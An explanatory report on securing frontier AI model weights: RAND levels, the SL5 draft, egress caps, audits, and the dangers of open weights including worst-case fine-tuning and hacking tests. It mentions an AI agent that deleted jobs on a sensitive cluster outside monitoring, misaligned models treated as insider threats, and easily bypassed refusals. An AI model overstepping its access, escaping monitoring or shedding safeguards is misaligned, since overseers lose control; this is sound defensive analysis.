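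From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software alone for the most important protections. One hardware measure is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a sealed area, so even the machine's administrator can't read it. The technology was not ready for routine use with large models when RAND wrote in 2024. In 2026, the leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted still ranked it the fourth most important area for work, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights the eighth.

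RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one unexpected flaw doesn't expose the weights. It doesn't present its lists of security measures as a compliance standard, so an assessor has to check that a company has the measures and also judge whether they would protect against the attackers that level is meant to stop.

### How a limit on outgoing data protects weights

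Leading models' weights take up terabytes, while a typical answer takes up a few kilobytes. A company can use this difference by installing hardware that caps how much data can leave the machines holding the weights. The minimum time to send out a full copy is

time = size of the weights / maximum outgoing rate.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second. That allows roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, plenty for many research teams. A thief using the entire allowance would need about 230 days to copy the weights, during which monitoring could detect the theft. But if a busy public service needs a cap of 4 megabytes a second, the same theft would take less than six days.

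The calculation helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful, with little loss of productivity, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work. It works well when the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, but badly for a popular product whose traffic all passes through one point. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive.

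### The SL5 standard of 2026

RAND outlined SL5 and said that nobody could achieve it yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, starts to turn that outline into specific requirements. The task force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 with participants from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. It wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

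They have in mind an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company's best models to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers, which makes the models easier to cut off from the internet.

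The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay fills some of them and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control requires two people to authorise certain commands but lets the organisation choose the commands. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations involving protected models and their encryption keys, and require at least one of the two people approving an operation on weights to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

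The network in their design has no outside connections. The weights stay inside it in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and digitally signed code can run. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. AI models run experiments outside the enclave, on machines with limited privileges. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

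#### Why it starts with facilities, hardware and staff

The first version covers only what a company must begin years ahead. A secure building needs continuous walls, shielding against electronic signals and entrances that admit one authorised person at a time, which are hard to add to a finished data centre. Chip makers must design security features before manufacturing a chip, so a company that asks for them afterwards must wait for another generation. Current AI chips fall short. The memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depends partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attack.

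Staffing also takes a long time. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with stricter checks, monitoring and contracts at the higher levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. A private company can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help.

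A company that met all 43 controls would still not be at SL5, because the draft leaves out most of the ordinary security measures that the level also requires. The draft describes a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat but doesn't yet include any measures designed specifically for one. Many of the defences against spies should also help against misaligned models, since a cap on outgoing data works whether a person or a model is trying to send it.

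The design also doesn't provide for public access. It covers development, training and internal use on a disconnected network, whereas a hosted product has to answer requests from the internet. RAND called for more research into serving customers at SL5. For now, requiring SL5 for release would effectively rule out ordinary hosted access, unless the company could show that a new design gave equal protection.

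### Why a secure weight file doesn't protect research insights

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the company made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's method to the techniques and design knowledge that improve models or make them cheaper to train. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five grades of attacker.

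These insights can be extremely valuable because they reduce the computing needed to train a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing required for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who obtained two years' worth of insights would need only an eighth as much computing to reach the same performance. They would still have to get the chips and data and train a model, so stolen insights lead to harm more slowly than stolen weights.

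The important part of an insight may fit into one sentence. A cap on outgoing data would delay the transfer of a 2-terabyte file for months, but it would not stop an employee from explaining an idea over dinner. Insights also exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of people who change jobs. The experts consulted for the study thought even the weakest attackers could exploit careless or talkative staff.

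The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. The first two insight levels mostly consist of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme for spotting insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 include isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would change daily work more than securing a weight file does.

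Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting insights first requires a suitable level of weight security, because the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two levels don't have to match. A company could reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights. Anyone who describes a company as "at level 4" should therefore specify the scale.

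### Where the leading companies stand

Outsiders have made most of the published estimates of companies' security levels, using limited public information. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible, but considered that level inadequate for models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Stein-Perlman thought xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state attackers was very implausible.

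Anthropic said at the time that it was protected against organised crime groups and corporate spies, which would have put it near SL3. But RAND's definition of SL3 requires a company to be able to stop insiders, and Anthropic's standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Stein-Perlman objected that this exclusion probably applied to many employees, and that an outside attacker can often get in by hacking an employee.

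Around the middle of 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3. It noted that Anthropic had adopted some measures that resemble SL4, including a strict list of permitted programs and a limit on outgoing data. But Anthropic enforced the data limit through the network rather than through the dedicated hardware that SL4 requires.

The two estimates suggest improvement over the year, but different people made them, and neither had inspected the companies. Company statements are more detailed in places, though they rarely give a RAND level. Anthropic said in its October 2026 safety roadmap update that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had concentrated on measuring how much the security reduced productivity and had not built matching physical protections. This is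 progress towards the higher levels, but Anthropic hasn't claimed to be at SL5, and the evidence doesn't suggest that it is.

### Whether the highest level is attainable, or worth the cost

Some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Some insisted that the weights could be secure only if a few dozen people or fewer had access, but others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Given this disagreement, nobody can promise that a company that completes the SL5 list will be safe from a determined state.

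But a company doesn't need perfect protection to reduce the risk. RAND defines OC4 operations as those that leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and OC5 operations as the handful they give the highest priority. SL4 would therefore stop most state operations even if SL5 proved impossible. Stronger protection also forces a state to choose its targets, because no state can give every company the highest priority.

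The objection about slower research is harder to answer. Under the SL5 draft, researchers would lose interactive access to the most important machines, and companies might be unable to train one model across several sites. A company that accepted this alone could fall behind less careful competitors, so Stein-Perlman thinks even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, although proper assurance would require it. If all the leading companies adopted it together, none would lose ground to the others, but someone would have to organise that.

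Nevo, listed first on RAND's 2024 report, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states. The paper proposed developing the tools for that defence first and deciding later when to use them. Developing the tools would not itself slow AI research, because companies could keep working normally until the protection became necessary. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and probably need government support.

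Anthropic has found it hard to judge in advance how burdensome weight security will be. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. Five months later, it had working prototypes. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leading company will evidently accept some delay for security, but permanent restrictions on daily research would be a much larger sacrifice.

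Keeping SL5 in reserve also has a timing problem. If switching it on takes six months, a company that waits for a capability test to show that a model needs it will leave the weights underprotected for up to that long. Nevo suggests building small secure facilities early, which could run models but not train them, and moving models there if they turn out to be dangerous. That would shorten the gap, but it wouldn't protect the weights from theft during training. To guard against that, a company would have to forecast a model's abilities before training it and choose the security level accordingly.

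## How an outside assessor would check who can reach the weights

An assessor cannot directly test the claim that a company is at SL3, because nobody can try every attack that the level should withstand. The assessor therefore has to break the claim into narrower ones, each of which a record or a test could prove false. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Question | Example of a claim | What the assessor examines |
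|---|---|---|
| Where is every copy? | Full copies exist in four named storage systems and nowhere else | The company's inventory, compared with searches of its storage, backups and partners' sites |
| Which accounts can read it? | At most 50, including accounts that software uses | The permissions that the systems actually enforce |
| Who approved them? | A second employee approved every grant of access | Approval records, matched to the grants |
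| How much data can leave, and how fast? | At most 100 kilobytes a second | The settings, traffic records and a trial transfer of a harmless file |
| What do the logs record? | Every attempt to read the weights, in a log that the servers' administrators can't edit | Whether a read that the assessor requests appears in the log |
| How quickly does access end? | Within an hour of someone leaving the job that required it | Staff departure dates, compared with the dates their access ended |

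Finding every copy is probably the hardest check. Brundage and colleagues note that a company may have many saved versions of a model, including variants for particular customers and weights transferred to a customer's data centre. A search can find files missing from the inventory, but not a copy on a drive in someone's desk. New tools may eventually help. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE designed to tie weights to approved machines. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it doesn't show that the method works in a data centre.

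A list of permissions can also leave people out. An administrator who can't read the weights today may be able to grant themselves permission tomorrow, so they should count towards the limit, as should outside staff with similar powers. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and its policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this must include espionage teams at those three companies. An assessor who examined only Anthropic's own staff list could not settle that dispute.

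For the last claim in the table, the company has to say when it starts measuring its response time. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. It stopped them within 90 minutes of finding out, but the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors never reached any weights, but a company in that position could report its response time as either 90 minutes or several weeks.

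### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

A written policy is the weakest evidence. An assessor can check it for gaps, such as requiring approval for employees without mentioning software accounts, but can't learn from it whether anyone follows the rules. Questionnaires that a company fills in about itself have the same weakness. For example, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that recommends protections based on the user's answers. The tool is useful for planning, but nobody checks the answers.

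The settings on a given date are better evidence, because the assessor can see who has access that day. But the company could remove accounts the day before the check and restore them the day after. A company can reduce this problem by testing its settings continually. Anthropic runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code, for instance to check that two machines that shouldn't exchange traffic still can't.

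Several months of records can show whether a protection kept working, if the company recorded the right things. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's human-feedback vendors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An assessor who saw no flags might have concluded that nobody had asked for anything dangerous. A log of access to weights could mislead in the same way, so the assessor should trigger an event and check whether the log records it.

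The commentary also describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover the agent. Staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared, so they might never have known if the agent had just read files.

Summaries of records can hide individual failures, so the assessor should also pick some access requests and trace each one to the original form, the approver and the date access ended. It also helps to ask approvers how they check requests, since someone who approves 40 in two minutes isn't really checking them. Tracing requests misses any access that bypassed the request system, so the assessor should also list the accounts that can read the weights and ask for the request behind each one.

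The strongest evidence comes from an authorised attack exercise, in which an independent team tries to reach the weights. Unlike the other checks, it doesn't depend on the company knowing its own weaknesses.

### What banks do

Bank regulators have organised such exercises for years. The Bank of England started its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and European Union rules now require the most important financial firms to undergo a similar test at least every three years. Specialists first study who would be likely to attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, while only a few employees know about the exercise. Afterwards, the testers go through the results with the defenders, and the bank agrees on a plan for repairs. Supervisors follow the process, so the bank can't simply ignore a bad result.

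An AI company could use the same method by having testers try to reach a harmless marker file stored under the same protection as the weights. The testers would report how far they got, whether anyone noticed them, and how long it took to be noticed.

Testers who reach the weights have proved that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret. Testers have a limited budget and must obey the law, so they can't blackmail an engineer or spend years getting a spy hired, as a state could. If a team with the skill of a criminal gang fails, that is some evidence that the company meets SL3, but very little that it meets SL4. It is also little evidence about the security of systems the company builds later.

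### Why a general security certificate is not enough

Many technology companies already have outside security audits. The best-known American kind is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls, the measures that protect its systems and data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. An assessor can ask for Type 2 evidence, which covers a period rather than one date, for every claim in the table.

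A company could have a clean Type 2 report and still protect its weights badly, because the company decides which systems the report covers and describes the controls that the auditor tests. If the report covers only the customer product, the auditor may never have looked at the research cluster. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, also lets a company set the scope of its certificate. Brundage and colleagues call this a boundary mismatch, in which a company protects its product well but leaves its training systems or stored weights exposed.

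Unlike RAND's levels, neither standard requires a company to withstand a particular grade of attacker. A SOC 2 auditor might confirm that managers review access every three months without asking whether all 400 people who have it should. The full report is therefore much more useful than the certificate or logo, because the assessor can check whether the covered systems include every place that holds weights and read about any tests that the controls failed.

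### An invented example

A company promises that at most 50 accounts can read its weights and that a second person approves every grant of access. The assessor finds that 400 accounts can read them. The company granted access 600 times over the past year, and some of those grants have since ended. The assessor picks 30 of the 600 grants at random and finds two that no second person approved.

The first promise was broken, because it allowed 50 accounts and the assessor found 400. This finding has no sampling error because the assessor counted every account. The extra accounts also make a hack more likely. If each account independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hacked in a year, the chance of at least one being hacked would be 33% with 400 accounts and 5% with 50.

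The second promise is broken too, because two grants had no recorded approval. The best estimate of the error rate is

2/30 ≈ 6.7%,

which would mean about 40 of the 600 grants. To find the uncertainty, let K be the true number of unapproved grants. The chance that a random sample of 30 contains exactly x of them is

P(x) = C(K, x) × C(600 − K, 30 − x) / C(600, 30),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The assessor rules out any K so low that a sample would contain two or more unapproved grants less than 2.5% of the time, and any K so high that it would contain two or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. That leaves values from 6 to 130, so the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1% to about 22%.

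This range is too wide for the assessor to conclude either that more than 5% of grants lacked approval or that fewer than 20% did. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of this size would still contain two or more unapproved grants about 45% of the time. A missing record also doesn't show that anyone misused the access, or even that nobody approved it, since someone may have agreed in conversation and forgotten to write it down. But without the record, the company can't show that its control worked.

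Even if the sample of 30 had contained no errors, the assessor could have been 95% confident only that no more than 55 of the 600 grants, or about 9%, lacked approval. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 235 records with no errors. If the grants and approvals are both in databases, it would be easier to have a program compare all 600 and use sampling only for questions that need judgement, such as whether the reasons for access were good enough.

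The assessor should also find out how the two failures happened. If the same administrator made both grants during an emergency, the assessor should check everything else that administrator approved. These figures are reliable only if the list of grants is complete, and someone hiding improper access would have reason to leave it off the list.

### What the AI Assurance Levels add

Two assessors could both report that they "audited" weight security after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe this difference by grading how much confidence an audit justifies. They are separate from RAND's levels, which grade a company's protection, so a thorough audit could establish with high assurance that a company's security is poor.

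| Level | Time and rough cost | Evidence relevant to weights | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's written statements and documents, and interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | At least several months; $1 million or more | Internal security documents, decision records, past incidents, samples of logs and interviews in several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
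| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any system, continuous monitoring and direct checks of all important security measures | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, tests of hardware samples and rewards for reporting theft | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

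Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They chose AAL-1 as the baseline because auditors can already do it and because it adds something to a company's self-assessment, although it wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries. Auditors at this level mostly test one AI system and rely on what the company tells them for much else.

At AAL-2, assessors base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence and can catch careless practices and basic security failures. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those that in the past year have produced a system no more than three months behind the best. Mistakes about these companies could do more harm, which justifies the extra cost. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors standardised their methods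 and found ways to protect trade secrets.

AAL-1 seems too low for weight security. An AAL-1 auditor of the invented company might have read the policy setting a limit of 50, interviewed the head of security and never discovered the 400 accounts. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would probably look for them.

The two highest levels are for cases where others have reason to suspect deception. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditors, and an oversight body sees their full reports. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

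### What companies and outside reviewers have published

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten measures that protect its weights. A second employee must approve requests for access, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic said it had tried to "broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, while adding protections for weights. The public appendix on weight security does not name any outside examiner of the measures or give results from testing them.

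Anthropic doesn't claim to stop insiders with access to the relevant systems, state programmes that specifically target it, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. According to the blog commentary, its August report redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying the six, so a reader can't tell whether two-person approval, for instance, has an important exception. Anthropic has a good security reason to keep such details private, but the redactions make an assessor with the unredacted version more valuable.

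In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic said it expected independent checks of its threat assessment, an audit of how well a sample of its controls worked, and regular test attacks by experts. If Anthropic published the scope of such an audit and the number of failures found, outsiders would learn much more than they can from a list of security measures.

Under a change that Anthropic made to its policy in April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. However, a review of one section isn't evidence about the others. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, but that doesn't indicate whether the model weights are secure.

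Outside ratings of weight security exist, but the public has seen little of the evidence for them. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

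If Anthropic is right, the assessors couldn't have counted its accounts or sampled its access requests, so their exact rating deserves only moderate confidence. Anthropic's objection does little to weaken their broader conclusion that the weights are vulnerable to states, because Anthropic itself excludes sophisticated state attackers from those it claims to stop.

Security researchers have also broken into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), but a break-in alone doesn't show that they could have reached any weights.

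### Why no audit can rule out an earlier theft

Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so an assessor who finds excellent protection in September can't tell whether someone copied them in March, before the company installed that protection. Logs from March would help, but they cover only certain systems, and an intruder with enough access may have changed them. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related secrets stolen, and think there have probably been many similar cases that the public doesn't know about.

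An assessor can sometimes rule out theft over a network. Suppose a usable copy of a model takes up at least 1 terabyte, and reliable hardware counters show that the machines holding it have sent out only 300 gigabytes since training began. Then nobody has sent a full copy from those machines over that network. Someone could still have removed a drive by hand or taken a backup stored in another building.

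Even an AAL-4 audit could not justify saying that nobody has stolen the weights, so the assessor should limit the finding to particular systems and dates, for example "we found no sign of unauthorised copying in these servers' logs between 1 March and 31 August".

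## When the weights themselves are published

Once a company publishes a model's weights, protecting them from theft no longer matters. It also permanently loses the filters, account checks and monitoring that outsiders test on a hosted product. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and they may be weak even before further training removes them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but that testers easily got past the refusals without altering the model.

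An evaluator who tests only the published version therefore misses the main danger. The evaluator should test the model after further training has made it as harmful as possible. In METR's rule, R + M < T, R becomes the score from that test. The margin, M, has to be larger than for a hosted model because the company can't tighten access later if the score rises. It has to cover cheaper computing, and better scaffolds and training methods that don't exist yet, for as long as the model is among the most dangerous that people can download.

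Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 20 of 50 hacking tasks after hostile training, the threshold is 30, and better methods let it solve about 4 more each year. If the company hosts the model and retests it every six months, a margin of 2 tasks below the threshold may be enough, since the model gains about 2 between tests. If the company publishes the weights and no better open model appears for three years, the model will pass the threshold by reaching 32, so the company should keep the weights private. If better open models overtake it within a year, it will have reached only 24 by then, but those newer models will need the same assessment.

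### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker would be a skilled group with good training software, its own data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

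They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero and left its general ability intact. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, small enough to be chance |
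| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the rest | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open models | Usually the best, mostly by small margins | Not tested |

Testing only the published version of a model can be misleading. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline.

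Hacking performance improved so little because the original model had never refused those tasks, and because most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early, which had little to do with hacking. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system.

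According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company based its decision to publish the weights on two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

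Outside groups contributed evidence but did not make the decision. SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four further biology tests, in which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. METR gave feedback. Two of the rival open models came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so the baseline for comparison changed while the study was under way.

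The finding that gpt-oss added little is the stronger of the two, because Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss retrained to be as dangerous as possible with rival models as released, which overstates the difference. The finding that gpt-oss fell short of High depends more on how well they elicited its abilities. They used fairly simple scaffolds and small sets of training data, and acknowledged that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

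### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Fine-tuning can't simply uncover knowledge that a model never learned. But filtering out only some of the relevant training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when training gpt-oss, and the model's biology scores were still about what would be expected from its general ability.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a more thorough filter. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program set aside any training document containing at least two words common in papers on hazardous biology. In the strictest version, they deleted all these documents, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of them and put harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did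 no visible damage to the models' general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material through further training, in which each step adjusts the weights once. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up.

| Protection | Against further training | Against relevant documents supplied with the question |
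|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods applied after the main training | Undone within several hundred steps, often a few dozen | Varies |
| Circuit breaking | Weakened quickly, even by training on unrelated text | Held |
| Filtered training data | Held up well for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking together | Held about as well as filtering alone, or slightly better | Held, but failed once the attacker also trained the model further |

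This is by far the best resistance in the table, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent for that long, and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. OpenAI's imagined attacker had a budget at least 10,000 times larger. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge with short questions, so the results don't show whether filtering would stop a leading model from guiding someone through laboratory work.

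The weakness to supplied documents matters because many people now give models a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right papers could read them without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is less reassuring when the user is a novice, who might need the model to choose and explain the papers.

Filtering is probably harder to apply to hacking, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming and long computer tasks. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on 23 October 2026. It cut hacking data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) says Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working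 exploits, and notes that nobody outside the company could check the launch figures until the weights came out.

### Outside tests of Chinese models

AISI published its results on 8 December, about a month after Moonshot published the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. On one of them, Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, that difference doesn't show that Kimi is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks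 and that each successful attack cost about $42.

Moonshot may still have reduced the model's ability to write exploits, since breaking into a network also takes planning and persistence. But the model remained at least as capable of breaking into networks as a closed model that the US government had considered dangerous enough to restrict in June.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the previous model, Kimi K3, before its weights came out. Moonshot began hosting K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. K3 was well behind the leading American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, whereas the best models managed it in 20 on average. But it completed The Last Ones, AISI's older simulated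 company network, in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported. It had announced the date before the institutes published anything, so defenders could take warning from the findings, but the release was not conditional on them.

K3 also shows how large a margin may need to be. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing used for further training. Anyone with comparable money, data and skill could have started from the weights published in July, though few groups have those resources. The two models took different hacking tests, so the gain can't be calculated exactly. But within about three months, further training seems to have turned a model well behind the leaders in July into one that matched a leading closed model from June. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss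 had produced no comparable gain in hacking, so a small gain in one company's experiment is weak evidence about what others could do with a different model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models indicates how long defenders have before an ability becomes available without safeguards. AISI and CAISI have estimated this lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, for the research group Epoch AI) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also estimate it.

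| Source and date | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability | 4 months on a broad index, up to 8 on long tasks |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry, undated | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
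| AISI, 8 December 2026 | Hacking | "Broadly held" since July |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. AISI suggested that trailing developers may tune their models more heavily for popular benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. The July hacking figures fit the second explanation. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, although AISI had fewer networks to test on and considered that result weaker evidence.

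Open models can quickly become more dangerous even if they stay about the same number of months behind closed ones. In July, AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By December, one open model had caught up with Mythos 5. Its weights came out five months after Mythos 5, which was about the same lag as before, but people could now download a far more capable model.

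### Marginal risk, and how small steps add up

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what people can already get:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some harmful task, and 10 succeed with tools that are already public. If releasing a new open model would raise that to 12, its marginal risk is 2 successes a year, not 12, because blocking the release would prevent only the 2 additional ones.

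This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can fail over a series of releases. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the number of successes by no more than 25%, and each new model raises it by 20%.

| | Successes a year | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 10 | – | – |
| After the first | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| After the second | 14.4 | 20% | 44% |
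| After the third | 17.3 | 20% | 73% |
| After the sixth | 29.9 | 20% | 199% |

All six releases pass, and the harm nearly triples. If the rule also capped the total at 15, the third release would fail. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem and recommended considering absolute risk as well, so that a series of open releases can't reach a dangerous level in small steps.

The models of 2026 followed a similar pattern. UK AISI and CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, scored 24% on a test of writing exploits and reached step 11 of 32 on average in The Last Ones. Kimi K3 scored 32% in July and reached step 17. A reviewer might have said that Kimi K3 added only modestly to what GLM-5.2 could already do. K3.1 Pro followed about three months later.

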